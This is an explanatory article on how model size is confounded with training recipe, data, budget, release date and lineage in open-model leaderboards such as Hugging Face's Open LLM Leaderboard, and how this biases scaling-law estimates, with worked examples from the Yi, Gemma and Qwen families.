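# Why model size is confounded with training recipe and provenance in open-model leaderboards, and what this does to scaling-law estimates

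## Scaling laws and public model leaderboards

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A scaling law is a fitted rule that relates a model's loss or score to its size, its training data or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to build, and forecasters use them to guess what larger models will be able to do.

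Researchers can estimate scaling laws in two ways. A laboratory can train a series of models and deliberately vary their size, or an analyst can take the published test scores of models released by many unrelated groups and fit a line to scores against size. The second method requires no new training and covers far larger models. But released models differ in many ways besides size, and those differences can affect the slope of the line.

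### One laboratory, one dataset

The standard example of the first method is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They trained Transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from a single collection of web pages. They kept most other settings fixed. By default, they used one optimiser, one learning-rate schedule, 250,000 training steps and batches of 512 sequences, though the largest models needed a different optimiser because of memory limits. They also found that the network's shape hardly mattered when the parameter count was fixed. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a 48-layer one of similar size.

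The loss here is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. For models with ample data, trained until they stopped improving, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a cut of 5 per cent. A tenfold increase cuts it by about 16 per cent. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope −0.076, which is why scaling plots nearly always have logarithmic axes.

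Even here, not everything else can be held constant as model size changes. A larger model overfits if the data does not grow with it, and Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model 8 times larger needs roughly 5 times the data to avoid a penalty. The fitted numbers are also specific to the web dataset and tokenizer they used. Still, they knew what differed between their models because they had made the changes themselves. They also supplied the approximation for training compute that most later work uses, 6 operations per parameter per training token, with 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass.

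### Lines through other people's models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on one knowledge test, MMLU-Pro, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and computed each model's training compute with the rule of 6. In a regression that adjusted for developer and release period, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of a correct answer. This multiplies the odds by 2.2, which would, for example, raise a model's accuracy from 50 to 69 per cent.

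Leaderboard data are attractive partly because they cover a wide range of compute. Models at the 95th percentile of that dataset used 1,321 times the compute of models at the 5th, and the compute behind the best-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period. No university group could train that series. Using existing results also avoids the cost of testing. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) give what they call a conservative estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their public collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Forecasters also usually want to know how the models people use, with all their tuning, perform on tests, and a controlled curve of loss on web text does not directly show this.

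An analyst who uses public leaderboard models cannot control how they differ. The models' developers chose the data, the length of training and the tuning, and often documented none of it.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Much of the work on this problem relies on a single source, the Open LLM Leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts model files for download. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the project began when one of its teams tried to reproduce published scores and found it nearly impossible, because each developer had chosen the test set-up that favored its own model. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions and used the same software. By the time it had tested about 7,400 models, the original tests had become less useful because models had reached human level on several of them, some models had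 apparently trained on the questions, and some of the official answers were wrong. Hugging Face opened a second version in June 2024 with six harder benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule.

The test settings in the table come from Hugging Face's documentation, and the question counts and average scores for the models on the leaderboard come from *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026).

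| Benchmark | Task | Solved examples in the prompt | Answer options | Questions | Average raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obeying explicit instructions, such as "include keyword x" | 0 | free answer | 531 | 42% |
| BBH | 23 hard tasks in reasoning and language | 3 | 2 to 19 | 5,758 | 49% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest of a set of school competition problems | 4 | free answer | 686 | 12% |
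| GPQA | Science questions written by PhD-level experts | 0 | 4 | 1,192 | 30% |
| MuSR | Puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries | 0 | 2, 3 or 5 | 712 | 43% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 5 | 10 | 11,864 | 34% |

A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of GPQA right and a tenth of MMLU-Pro, so raw scores are hard to average. The leaderboard rescales each one so that guessing earns 0 and perfection 100:

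normalised score = 100 × (raw − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate)

Yi-1.5-34B, a model from the Chinese developer 01-ai, answered 36.6 per cent of GPQA correctly, which gives a normalised score of 15.4. The related Yi-Coder-9B-Chat answered 24.7 per cent correctly, slightly worse than guessing, so its normalised score is 0. The headline figure is the mean of the six normalised scores. Rescaling changes any slope fitted to the scores, because a raw point on GPQA is worth 1.33 normalised points and a raw point on IFEval is worth exactly one.

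Submission was open to the public. Hugging Face took any model that ran in a stable version of its standard software library and excluded closed models, which it could not rerun on its own machines. The entries were of several kinds:

- A base model has learned from a large body of general text and has had no tuning for particular tasks.
- A fine-tune is an existing model after further training on narrower data; chat models are fine-tunes that have learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation.
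- A merge combines the parameters of two or more existing models into a new one.
- A quantised copy is the same model with its parameters stored at lower numerical precision, for instance 4 bits each instead of 16.

Hugging Face itself warned that merges can post superior test results that do not always carry over to real use.

Hugging Face's results table has columns for parameter count, model type, precision, architecture, base model, upload date and submission date. Other columns mark whether the model is a merge, whether it is a mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of its parameters on each token), and whether the test used a chat template, the formatting that separates a user's words from the model's. Each model's name includes the account that uploaded it. The table has no columns for the number of training tokens, the content of the training data or the training compute.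 An analyst with only this table cannot apply the rule of 6, so "scale" on the leaderboard nearly always means parameters.

The columns that do exist can be unreliable. In September 2024, one account submitted two 7.3-billion-parameter models with six identical scores, but the type column lists one as a chat model and the other as a domain-specific fine-tune. Hardy and colleagues dropped six entries with no positive parameter count, leaving 4,281 from 714 accounts. They combine the account with whether the model and its base are still available to form a label they call the contributor. This is a rough proxy for provenance, meaning who made a model and what it descends from. They caution against reading it as the effect of a person, since it combines the source of a submission, how well its uploader documented it, and unrecorded differences in training.

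The maintainers closed submissions on 13 March 2025, saying that the six benchmarks did not test the reasoning and agentic abilities in which models were then improving. By that date, the second version held 4,576 models of 64 architectures, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026).

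Nothing available in 2026 does quite the same job as the closed leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes the company's current decentralised system, in which model owners and others add scores to a model's own page. A badge shows whether each result is verified or community-provided, and the scores feed a separate leaderboard for each benchmark. Batzner and colleagues assembled a far larger collection than the old leaderboard, with 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks drawn from papers, other leaderboards and test logs. One drawback for estimating the effect of size is that, averaged over the collection's 31 source formats, only 3 per cent of records include the parameter count. Test procedures also vary between sources. LLaMA 65B, for example, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because two groups ran the test with different software. Researchers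 were still analysing the closed leaderboard in 2026 because it is unusual in having thousands of models, a size for almost every one and a common test procedure.

### Reading a slope

The simplest scaling regression on such data is

score = a + b × log10(N)

The base-10 logarithm of N goes up by 1 when N goes up tenfold, so the scaling slope b is the number of points associated with a tenfold increase in parameters. A doubling is associated with 0.30 × b points.

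In May 2024, for example, 01-ai uploaded Yi-1.5 base models with 6.1, 8.8 and 34.4 billion parameters, and their leaderboard averages are 16.7, 22.2 and 25.6. The least-squares line through these scores has a slope of 10.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters, or about 3 points per doubling. But the line is fitted to only three models, and the slope is 33 points per tenfold increase between the smallest and middle models and only 6 between the middle and largest.

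A straight line also cannot go on for ever, since scores stop at 100. Mertens and colleagues deal with this by modelling the log-odds of the score. Kearns, working with the BBH tasks, fits an S-shaped curve that starts from the guess rate c:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log N − β)))

Here β sets the model size at which the score is halfway between chance and perfect, and α sets how steeply the score rises with size. Kearns uses natural logarithms, so α must be multiplied by 2.3 to give the slope per tenfold increase.

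The chat version of the largest Yi-1.5 model has the same 34.4 billion parameters as its base model but averages 33.4, which is 7.7 points higher. About 5.4 of those points come from IFEval, a test that Hugging Face says tends to favour chat models. Tuning therefore raised the average by three quarters of the gain the line predicts for a tenfold increase in parameters.

Comparisons across developers can be even more misleading. The table includes a 69-billion-parameter model, miqu-1-70b-sf, uploaded in January 2024 with an average of 29.1, and a 14.8-billion-parameter fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, uploaded a year later with an average of 41.9. A line through those two has a slope of minus 19 points per tenfold increase in parameters. This slope is not evidence that adding parameters lowers scores, because the models also differ in upload date and base model, and only the smaller one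 was tested with a chat template.

### Confounding

Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more years of reading. Age is a confounder, meaning that it affects the outcome and is also associated with the supposed cause, but not because that cause produces it. A regression of reading scores on shoe size would therefore show a substantial positive slope, even though shoe size has no effect on reading.

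Controlled experiments show that parameter count has its own effect on performance, but the size of that effect is hard to estimate from a leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues argue that model size in open ecosystems is confounded with deployment and provenance, in which they include training recipes, data mixtures and compute budgets. These factors affect a model's score and differ systematically between large and small models. A line fitted to all the models therefore attributes some of their effect to size, making the effect of size look larger or smaller than it is. The leaderboard omits most of the information an analyst would need to separate the two.

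## What "the effect of size" can mean

A regression of leaderboard scores on parameter count produces a slope even if the analyst hasn't decided what the slope should measure. *What Is Your Estimand?*, a methods article on quantitative research, asks researchers to first define their target in terms that "exist outside of any statistical model". People who ask how much size matters may mean any of at least four targets, and the answers can differ by a factor of two.

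### Four targets

An engineer with a fixed collection of text may have to decide how large a model to train on it. The relevant quantity is the fixed-data effect, which is the gain from using ten times as many parameters while keeping the rest of the training, including the number of tokens, the same.

Developers who train a series of models usually give the larger ones more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, and *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) lists several published series that keep a constant ratio. The proportional-data effect is the gain from using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, with the rest of the recipe unchanged. A laboratory needs it to judge whether the next larger model in a series is worth building. Sometimes developers can't raise the token count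 without changing the data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that good text is often so scarce that developers train on the same text several times, and each further pass helps less.

A formula from Kaplan and colleagues shows how far apart these two effects can be. They fitted the loss to model size N and dataset size D together:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^0.8 + D_c / D]^0.095

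where N_c is 8.8 × 10^13 and D_c is 5.4 × 10^13. The formula gives the following losses for sizes and datasets within the range they trained.

| | 2 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 2.94 | 2.84 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.71 | 2.44 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold cuts the loss by 8 per cent with 2 billion tokens and by 14 per cent with 20 billion, so even the fixed-data effect depends on how much data there is. If the tokens also rise tenfold, the cut is 17 per cent.

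A government that restricts chip exports changes how much computing power developers have but does not set their parameter or token counts. It therefore needs to know the compute effect, which is the gain from ten times the training compute when the developer uses it as well as it can. Forecasters who start from projected compute need the same quantity. Mertens and colleagues' compute slope comes close to this effect because it adjusts for developer and release period. They conclude that no firm or country is likely to keep a lead in frontier AI without access to rapidly growing compute.

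Estimates of the best way to divide compute between model size and training data have changed. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as many tokens, which would reduce the loss by 11 per cent. For the same increase, *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a more even split, with 3.5 times the computation per token and 2.9 times as many tokens. Many developers instead train a small model on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the training budget, because running a model for its users typically costs much more than training it (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Distillation Scaling Laws*).

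Someone choosing a model to download may only want to guess its score from its parameter count. For that they need the plain association, which is the average difference in score between released models whose sizes differ tenfold, including the effects of everything that tends to come with size. This doesn't require imagining a change to any model. The slope of a simple regression estimates it directly, and a forecaster can use it as long as developers keep choosing sizes and recipes as they did before. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026), a study of how recall falls as a prompt contains more items to remember, presents its line through 11 models as a description of that group. It calls the line and its separate contrast between older and newer recipes "different comparisons, not two estimates of one effect".

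### A causal diagram

A causal diagram shows which of these targets a regression can estimate. It needs six variables: budget, developer skill, date, size, recipe and score. An arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second.

Arrows run from budget, skill and date to both size and recipe. A richer developer can afford a larger model and more tokens, a skilled one may reach the same score with a smaller model and cleaner data, and one working later can copy published improvements. Another arrow runs from size to recipe, because a developer who chooses a larger model will usually gather more text for it. Arrows also run from size and recipe to score, and budget, skill and date affect the score only through these two.

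The token count is part of the recipe, and it connects size to score in two ways. If a developer uses more text because the model is larger, the extra text is a mediator, a step through which size affects the score. If a larger budget pays for both more text and a larger model, the budget is a confounder, and the extra text carries its influence to the score. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) explains that adjusting for a common cause of the treatment and the outcome removes bias, whereas adjusting for a mediator blocks part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

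An analyst who wants the fixed-data effect must therefore hold the token count fixed. For the proportional-data effect, the same adjustment is a mistake, because it removes the gain from the additional text. Simply leaving tokens out does not solve the problem either, since richer developers may use more text than the size of their models would lead one to expect. A better choice is to adjust for the number of tokens per parameter. Suppose that nothing else about the recipe varies with size and that

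score = a + b × log10(N) + c × log10(D)

Rewriting this equation with a different second variable changes the coefficient on size, although the fit is identical.

| Variable held fixed | Coefficient on log10(N) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, D | b | Fixed-data effect |
| Tokens per parameter, D/N | b + c | Proportional-data effect |
| Training compute, 6ND | b − c | Gain from a larger model trained on proportionally less text |

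Adjusting for training compute estimates how scores change when a fixed compute budget is divided differently between parameters and tokens. With compute held constant, a model with ten times the parameters is trained on a tenth of the tokens, so the coefficient on size can be zero or negative even if more parameters and more text both raise scores. To estimate the effect of compute itself, the analyst should include compute in the regression and leave out parameters and tokens, because both are ways the developer uses the compute.

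If every model in a dataset has the same number of tokens per parameter, b and c cannot be estimated separately, because log10(D) is log10(N) plus a constant and the data determine only b + c. Kricheli and colleagues prove a version of this for the curved formulas that researchers fit to loss. When the exponents for size and data are close, as they usually are, very different ways of dividing the effect between size and data fit the training runs almost equally well. The team also trained about 1,900 small models. In 97.3 per cent of comparisons, laws fitted to runs with scattered token-to-parameter ratios predicted the loss of held-out models better than laws fitted to runs at a set of fixed ratios. Of 24 published designs they checked, 13 had too little variation in the ratio to meet their threshold.

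Public models have a similar problem. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) fits a law to six groups of openly released models and reports that size and token count are correlated across them, so a change in one exponent can offset a change in the other. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls the missing condition positivity, which means that the data must include cases at each level of the treatment for every value of the variables the analyst holds fixed. To estimate the fixed-data effect, an analyst needs large and small models trained on the same number of tokens.

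Post-training raises the same issue. Both data effects assume an unchanged recipe, so the analyst should compare base models with base models and chat models with chat models. For the compute effect, adjusting for tuning would remove part of the gain, because a developer with a larger budget can spend some of it on better tuning. The reason for the tuning also matters, and a column that marks a model as "chat" does not show it. Extra tuning is a consequence of size if hobbyists fine-tune small models more often because they are cheap to tune, but it is a source of confounding if one company both builds larger models and tunes them better because it has more money.

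Adjusting for every variable in the table isn't safe either. Cinelli and colleagues warn that controlling for a consequence of the outcome also creates bias. Download counts would be an example, since people download models that score well.

### The same recipe at another size

Both data effects depend on the idea of training a model by the same recipe at another size. *Causal Inference* uses weight gain to show how such an idea can fail. In its example, a man gains 20 kilograms by exercising less and dies of a heart attack at 49. In a parallel universe, he gains the same 20 kilograms by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. The effect of gaining 20 kilograms has no single value until someone specifies how he gains them. The specification can omit details that do not affect the outcome, such as whether people in a study of running and health go clockwise or anticlockwise around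 the park.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that an effect doesn't depend on how its cause was produced. He says we can talk about how tyre pressure affects a ride without saying whether someone changed the pressure by adding air or by heating it. He takes the effect of obesity to be the result of an ideal change to the body that leaves diet and exercise alone. But he accepts that body mass index is a crude proxy, and that describing obesity properly would need many measurements.

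This dispute matters less for language models, because an engineer can set the parameter count directly. Both positions still require a description of size that captures what affects the score. For ordinary dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the parameter count is nearly enough. The network's shape hardly mattered in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, so the description can omit it.

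Some settings have to change with model size even when the recipe stays the same. In Tian and colleagues' experiments with mixture-of-experts models, for each tenfold increase in compute, the best learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) fell by about 30 per cent and the best batch size more than doubled. Keeping both constant would handicap the larger model, so "the same recipe" has to mean the same rule for choosing the settings.

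*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the harder cases by excluding fine-tunes, merges and mixtures of experts from its study of 92 public models. This makes the models easier to compare, but many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are of these kinds.

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the next-token probabilities of a teacher, which is usually larger. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that a student's loss depends on its own size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's loss, while the teacher's size and data matter only through the teacher's loss. A developer who repeats the recipe with a larger student must either keep the same teacher or train a better one, and these choices give two different, well-defined effects of size. A better teacher may not help,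 because beyond a certain point the students in these experiments got worse as their teachers improved.

Distillation also complicates the compute effect, because applying the rule of 6 to the student leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation beats ordinary training, up to some compute budget, if a suitable teacher already exists. If the developer has to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training is the better use of compute. A small model's score can therefore depend on the size of its teacher, and a regression that treats each model as a separate case cannot represent that dependence.

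Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes, the total parameter count and the number of parameters active on each token. Tian and colleagues trained one with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and it slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model looks inefficient by total size, which is nearly three times that of the dense model, but seven times as efficient by active size. Tian and colleagues conclude that neither count is a reliable guide to performance.

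How a developer enlarges a mixture-of-experts model matters. Tian and colleagues define a family by fixing the number of experts and the share in use, then scaling only the network's width and depth, which gives "the same recipe at another size" a clear meaning. But *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) includes experiments that make the experts larger and fewer. This raises the active parameter count while the total stays constant, so a regression on total parameters would show no change in size.

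A quantised copy has as many parameters as the original, so comparing the two doesn't measure the effect of size. A developer can repeat the recipe at another size by training a larger model in the same way and quantising it by the same method. But the damage from quantisation can vary with the original training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that in openly released models this damage rises abruptly as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, whatever the amount of data. Two models quantised to the same precision may therefore have lost different amounts of performance.

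Some developers train models at low precision, and researchers often describe the result as a smaller effective size. In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), a model with N parameters trained at 4 bits performs like a full-precision model with ρN parameters. If ρ were 0.8, a 10-billion-parameter model would perform like one with 8 billion. As long as ρ is the same at every size, this shifts the scaling line sideways without changing its slope, because log(ρN) equals log ρ plus log N. The slope would change if a leaderboard contained low-precision models mainly at one end of the size range.

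Averaging the parameters of two 7-billion-parameter models produces a third model of the same size, so if it scores higher than either parent, none of the gain comes from size. To repeat the recipe at 70 billion parameters, a developer would need two 70-billion-parameter parents with the same training histories. If the original parents were fine-tuned by different people on their own data, nobody may have made the larger versions or kept the information needed to make them. The fixed-data effect for a merge is definable in principle, but a leaderboard will rarely contain the models needed to measure it.

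## How size becomes entangled with recipe, budget and origin

Large and small models on a leaderboard differ in recipe for at least six reasons. Some apply within a model family, when a developer trains its small and large models differently. Others apply between families, because different organisations release large and small models, or because the models came out in different years. Comparing only members of the same family removes the differences between families but not those within them. A line fitted to scores against model size is too steep if larger models tend to have better recipes, and too flat if they tend to have worse ones.

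### Tokens and data mixture

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more tokens than the smaller ones. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained every size of Qwen3 on the same 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3 came out after the Open LLM Leaderboard had closed, but the Qwen Team documented in detail what did and did not change with size. The table gives MMLU-Pro scores for base models, and the Qwen Team tested both families with the same procedure.

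| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 9.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 1,000 | 29.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 1,000 | 44.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 trillion | 520 | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 trillion | 9,000 | 50.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 36 trillion | 2,600 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 36 trillion | 1,100 | 65.5% |

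Gemma 3's score rises by 28.5 points per tenfold increase in size between 4 and 27 billion parameters, while Qwen3's rises by only 16.6 between 4 and 32 billion. Part of the difference probably comes from the amount of training text, since the largest Gemma 3 model was trained on 3.5 times as many tokens as the 4-billion-parameter one. We cannot tell from these scores how much of it does, because the two families also differ in data and training method, and Qwen3 already scores much higher at 4 billion parameters.

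Gemma 3's slope is steeper than the fixed-data effect because it includes the gain from the additional tokens. Both families' slopes are flatter than the proportional-data effect because tokens per parameter fall as the models get larger, by about half in Gemma 3 and by seven eighths in Qwen3 over the ranges just compared.

The Qwen3 base models come fairly close to a controlled series. All of them were trained in the same three stages: more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and then hundreds of billions from long documents. The team used fitted scaling laws to choose each model's learning rate and batch size, so these settings differed between models but were chosen by the same method. A few details still vary with size. For example, the three smallest models use the same embedding matrix for input and output, while the larger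 dense models use separate ones.

Data mixtures differ more between families. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3 on twice as many tokens as its predecessor, Qwen2.5, and on 119 languages instead of 29. Liu and colleagues point out that a token count is not enough, since a trillion tokens would be useless if every one were the word "the". They also note that small models trained on curated data sometimes beat larger ones trained on more tokens. Differences in mixture can therefore make the slope across families steeper or flatter, depending on which developers had the better data.

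### Distillation and pruning

Some developers give their small models help that the largest model does not get. Google's Gemma 2 family has models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and *Gemma 2* (2024) describes how the smaller models learned from a large teacher. At each position in the text, training minimised

−Σ P_T(x) log P_S(x)

where P_T(x) and P_S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x, and the sum runs over possible next tokens. Ordinary training uses the same formula with P_T set to 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. A distilled student also learns which other tokens would have been plausible, so it gets more information from the same text.

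Comparing models from the same family does not remove the confounding between size and recipe. If distillation raises the scores of only the small models, it flattens the slope of score against size within the family. Google again used distillation to pretrain Gemma 3, this time sampling 256 of the teacher's token probabilities at each position. Giving every size a teacher makes the recipes more alike, although a small student may still gain more than a large one from the same teacher.

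Pruning has a similar effect. The developer removes parts of a trained model and then trains the remainder relatively briefly. Nvidia made Minitron 4B this way from a larger model. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at 10^21.4 operations. By the rule of 6, that corresponds to about 100 billion tokens, a fortieth of what Google used for Gemma 3 4B. A total that small covers the training after pruning but not the compute used to train the larger model.

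Minitron 4B has a normalised MMLU-Pro score of 18.0. Google's older Flan-UL2 scored 16.6 with about 50 times the recorded compute. Some of that gap in compute reflects better methods, but some of it exists because Minitron was pruned from a larger model whose training compute is missing from Minitron's recorded total. Pruning makes a small model look unusually good for its size on a plot against parameters, and the missing compute puts it too far to the left on a plot against compute.

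### Budget

Few organisations have the resources to train a large model from scratch. Google used 512 of its TPU chips to train the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 6,144 of a more powerful type to train the 27-billion-parameter one. In *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025) found that relatively few models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had been pretrained from scratch by their submitters. They attribute this to the cost of good data and advanced hardware, which usually only large corporations can afford.

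An organisation with that much money can also pay for better data. For Qwen3, the Qwen Team used one of its earlier models to extract text from PDF-like documents and another to clean the result, which produced trillions of additional tokens. It generated more text with specialised mathematics and coding models. It then labelled over 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, and chose the training mixture after extensive experiments on small models. A university group that can afford to train only a 1-billion-parameter model probably cannot do all this. Mertens and colleagues find that every major developer in their data gets better performance from a given amount of compute than small developers do.

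Developers with bigger budgets therefore tend to train larger models and use better recipes, which makes the slope across developers too steep. However, they also release small models, so size and recipe quality are only loosely linked. The smallest Qwen3 model, for example, was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as the largest. The bias is likely to be worse in a dataset with many small models from academic groups than in one where nearly all the small models come from large companies.

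A shortage of compute may also lead developers to improve their recipes. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, report that after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, Chinese researchers shifted towards topics such as model compression and cheaper fine-tuning. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. If developers who cannot build larger models get more out of small ones, budget makes the slope flatter. The evidence is indirect, since Jin and colleagues counted research papers and did not measure training efficiency.

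### Post-training

Although the Qwen3 base models share a pretraining recipe, the chat models do not share a post-training recipe. The Qwen Team put its two flagships, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, through four stages:

- fine-tuning on long worked solutions;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and receives rewards for good answers, using 3,995 problems with checkable answers;
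- further fine-tuning so that the model could either reason at length or answer directly;
- reinforcement learning on more than 20 other kinds of task.

The Qwen Team instead distilled the five dense models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, from the flagships. It first trained them on answers the flagships had generated. The smaller models then generated their own answers, and training moved their token probabilities towards those of a flagship. The team reports that this took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process and gave better results for small models.

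The small models' scores therefore depend partly on reinforcement learning that the developer applied only to the large ones. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports scores on IFEval, which tests whether models obey explicit instructions. When the models reason before answering, they score 72.5 at 1.7 billion parameters, 81.9 at 4 billion and 85.0 at 8 billion. Scores then level off, at 85.4 for 14 billion, 85.0 for 32 billion and 83.4 for 235 billion. But the base models' MMLU-Pro scores keep rising, from 56.7 at 8 billion parameters to 68.2 at 235 billion.

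Distillation could explain why the IFEval scores level off, because the smaller models learned from the teachers they nearly match. Alternatively, following instructions may require little more than 8 billion parameters. To separate these explanations, the developer would have to post-train every size the same way.

In Qwen3, the difference in post-training favours the small models and flattens the slope within the family. Another developer could create the opposite bias by tuning its flagship for months and each smaller model for only a few days.

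### Release date

Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer and share much of their architecture, so comparing them shows how much a newer recipe can change the relation between size and score. The Qwen Team reports that the Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters perform about as well as Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion, respectively. By that account, one generation of improvements raised performance about as much as doubling the model's size. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-72B on 10 of 15 benchmarks and trails it on the other five, which include two multilingual tests.

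On MMLU-Pro the change is larger. Qwen3-14B scores 61.0 and Qwen2.5-72B scores 58.1, so a line through the two falls about 4 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Within each family, every larger dense model scores higher. The slope between the two models is negative because the larger one has the older training recipe.

This pattern can affect a whole dataset. The largest dense Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion parameters and the largest dense Qwen3 model has 32 billion, so in a collection of dense models from both generations, the largest would be an old one. If the collection also includes mixture-of-experts models, the largest would be the Qwen3 flagship, which has a newer recipe, 235 billion total parameters, and better scores than Qwen2.5-72B on all 15 benchmarks. But the flagship uses only 22 billion parameters on each token, which makes it smaller than Qwen2.5-72B by that count. The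 direction of the bias from release date thus depends on which models the analyst includes and how they count parameters.

*From Parameters to Performance* (2025) finds that open models' average scores generally rise with size but dip among models with 10 to 20 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both improve steadily through that range. Qwen3's MMLU-Pro score, for example, rises from 56.7 at 8 billion parameters to 61.0 at 14 billion and 65.5 at 32 billion. The dip more likely reflects other differences in the models of that size, such as their age and base model, than an effect of size itself.

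Release dates can also vary within a family. In August 2025 the Qwen Team released a new version of its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model. The original version scored 58.0 on MMLU-Pro when answering directly, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.4. The new 4-billion-parameter version scored 69.6. Doubling the size is therefore associated with a gain of 5.4 points over the original small model, but a loss of 6.2 points relative to the new one. Adjusting for family would not reveal this difference, because both small models are in the Qwen3 family and have the same number of parameters.

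### Fine-tunes, merges and lineage

Most leaderboard entries are community derivatives rather than original releases by large developers. Jin and colleagues classified 1,981 models of American and Chinese origin from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and found 1,792 community derivatives (90 per cent) and 189 official releases. *Understanding LLM Development Through Longitudinal Study* (2024) reports that tuned models came to dominate a Korean leaderboard even more heavily, with purely pretrained models falling from 37 per cent of submissions at the start to none in August 2024.

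Community members mostly work on small models. Vake and colleagues found that most entries in the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and that models with at most 15 billion received about 85 per cent of downloads. Vake and colleagues suggest that people prefer models they can run on their own machines or adapt with free online computing. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on a high-end consumer graphics card, while a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which is too much for such a card.

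The amount of tuning a model attracts therefore depends on its size. Jin and colleagues compared the best derivatives with the best official releases in three size classes: below 10 billion parameters, 10 to 30 billion, and 30 billion or more. In each class the best derivatives repeatedly matched or beat the official models, and their advantage was largest among the small ones. Jin and colleagues suggest that large official models are already closer to the best attainable performance. The number of attempts could also explain some of the pattern, since the best of 300 fine-tunes will usually score higher than the best of 30 even if the typical fine-tune is no better. Community tuning therefore probably flattens a line through the best models of each size. Its effect on a line through all models is less certain, because many fine-tunes may score lower than the model they started from.

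The community also chooses different base models at different sizes. Jin and colleagues counted the derivatives, which they call follow-ups, of four official chat models from Alibaba and Meta:

| Official model | Developer | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Alibaba | 207 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Meta | 55 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | 33 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Meta | 287 |

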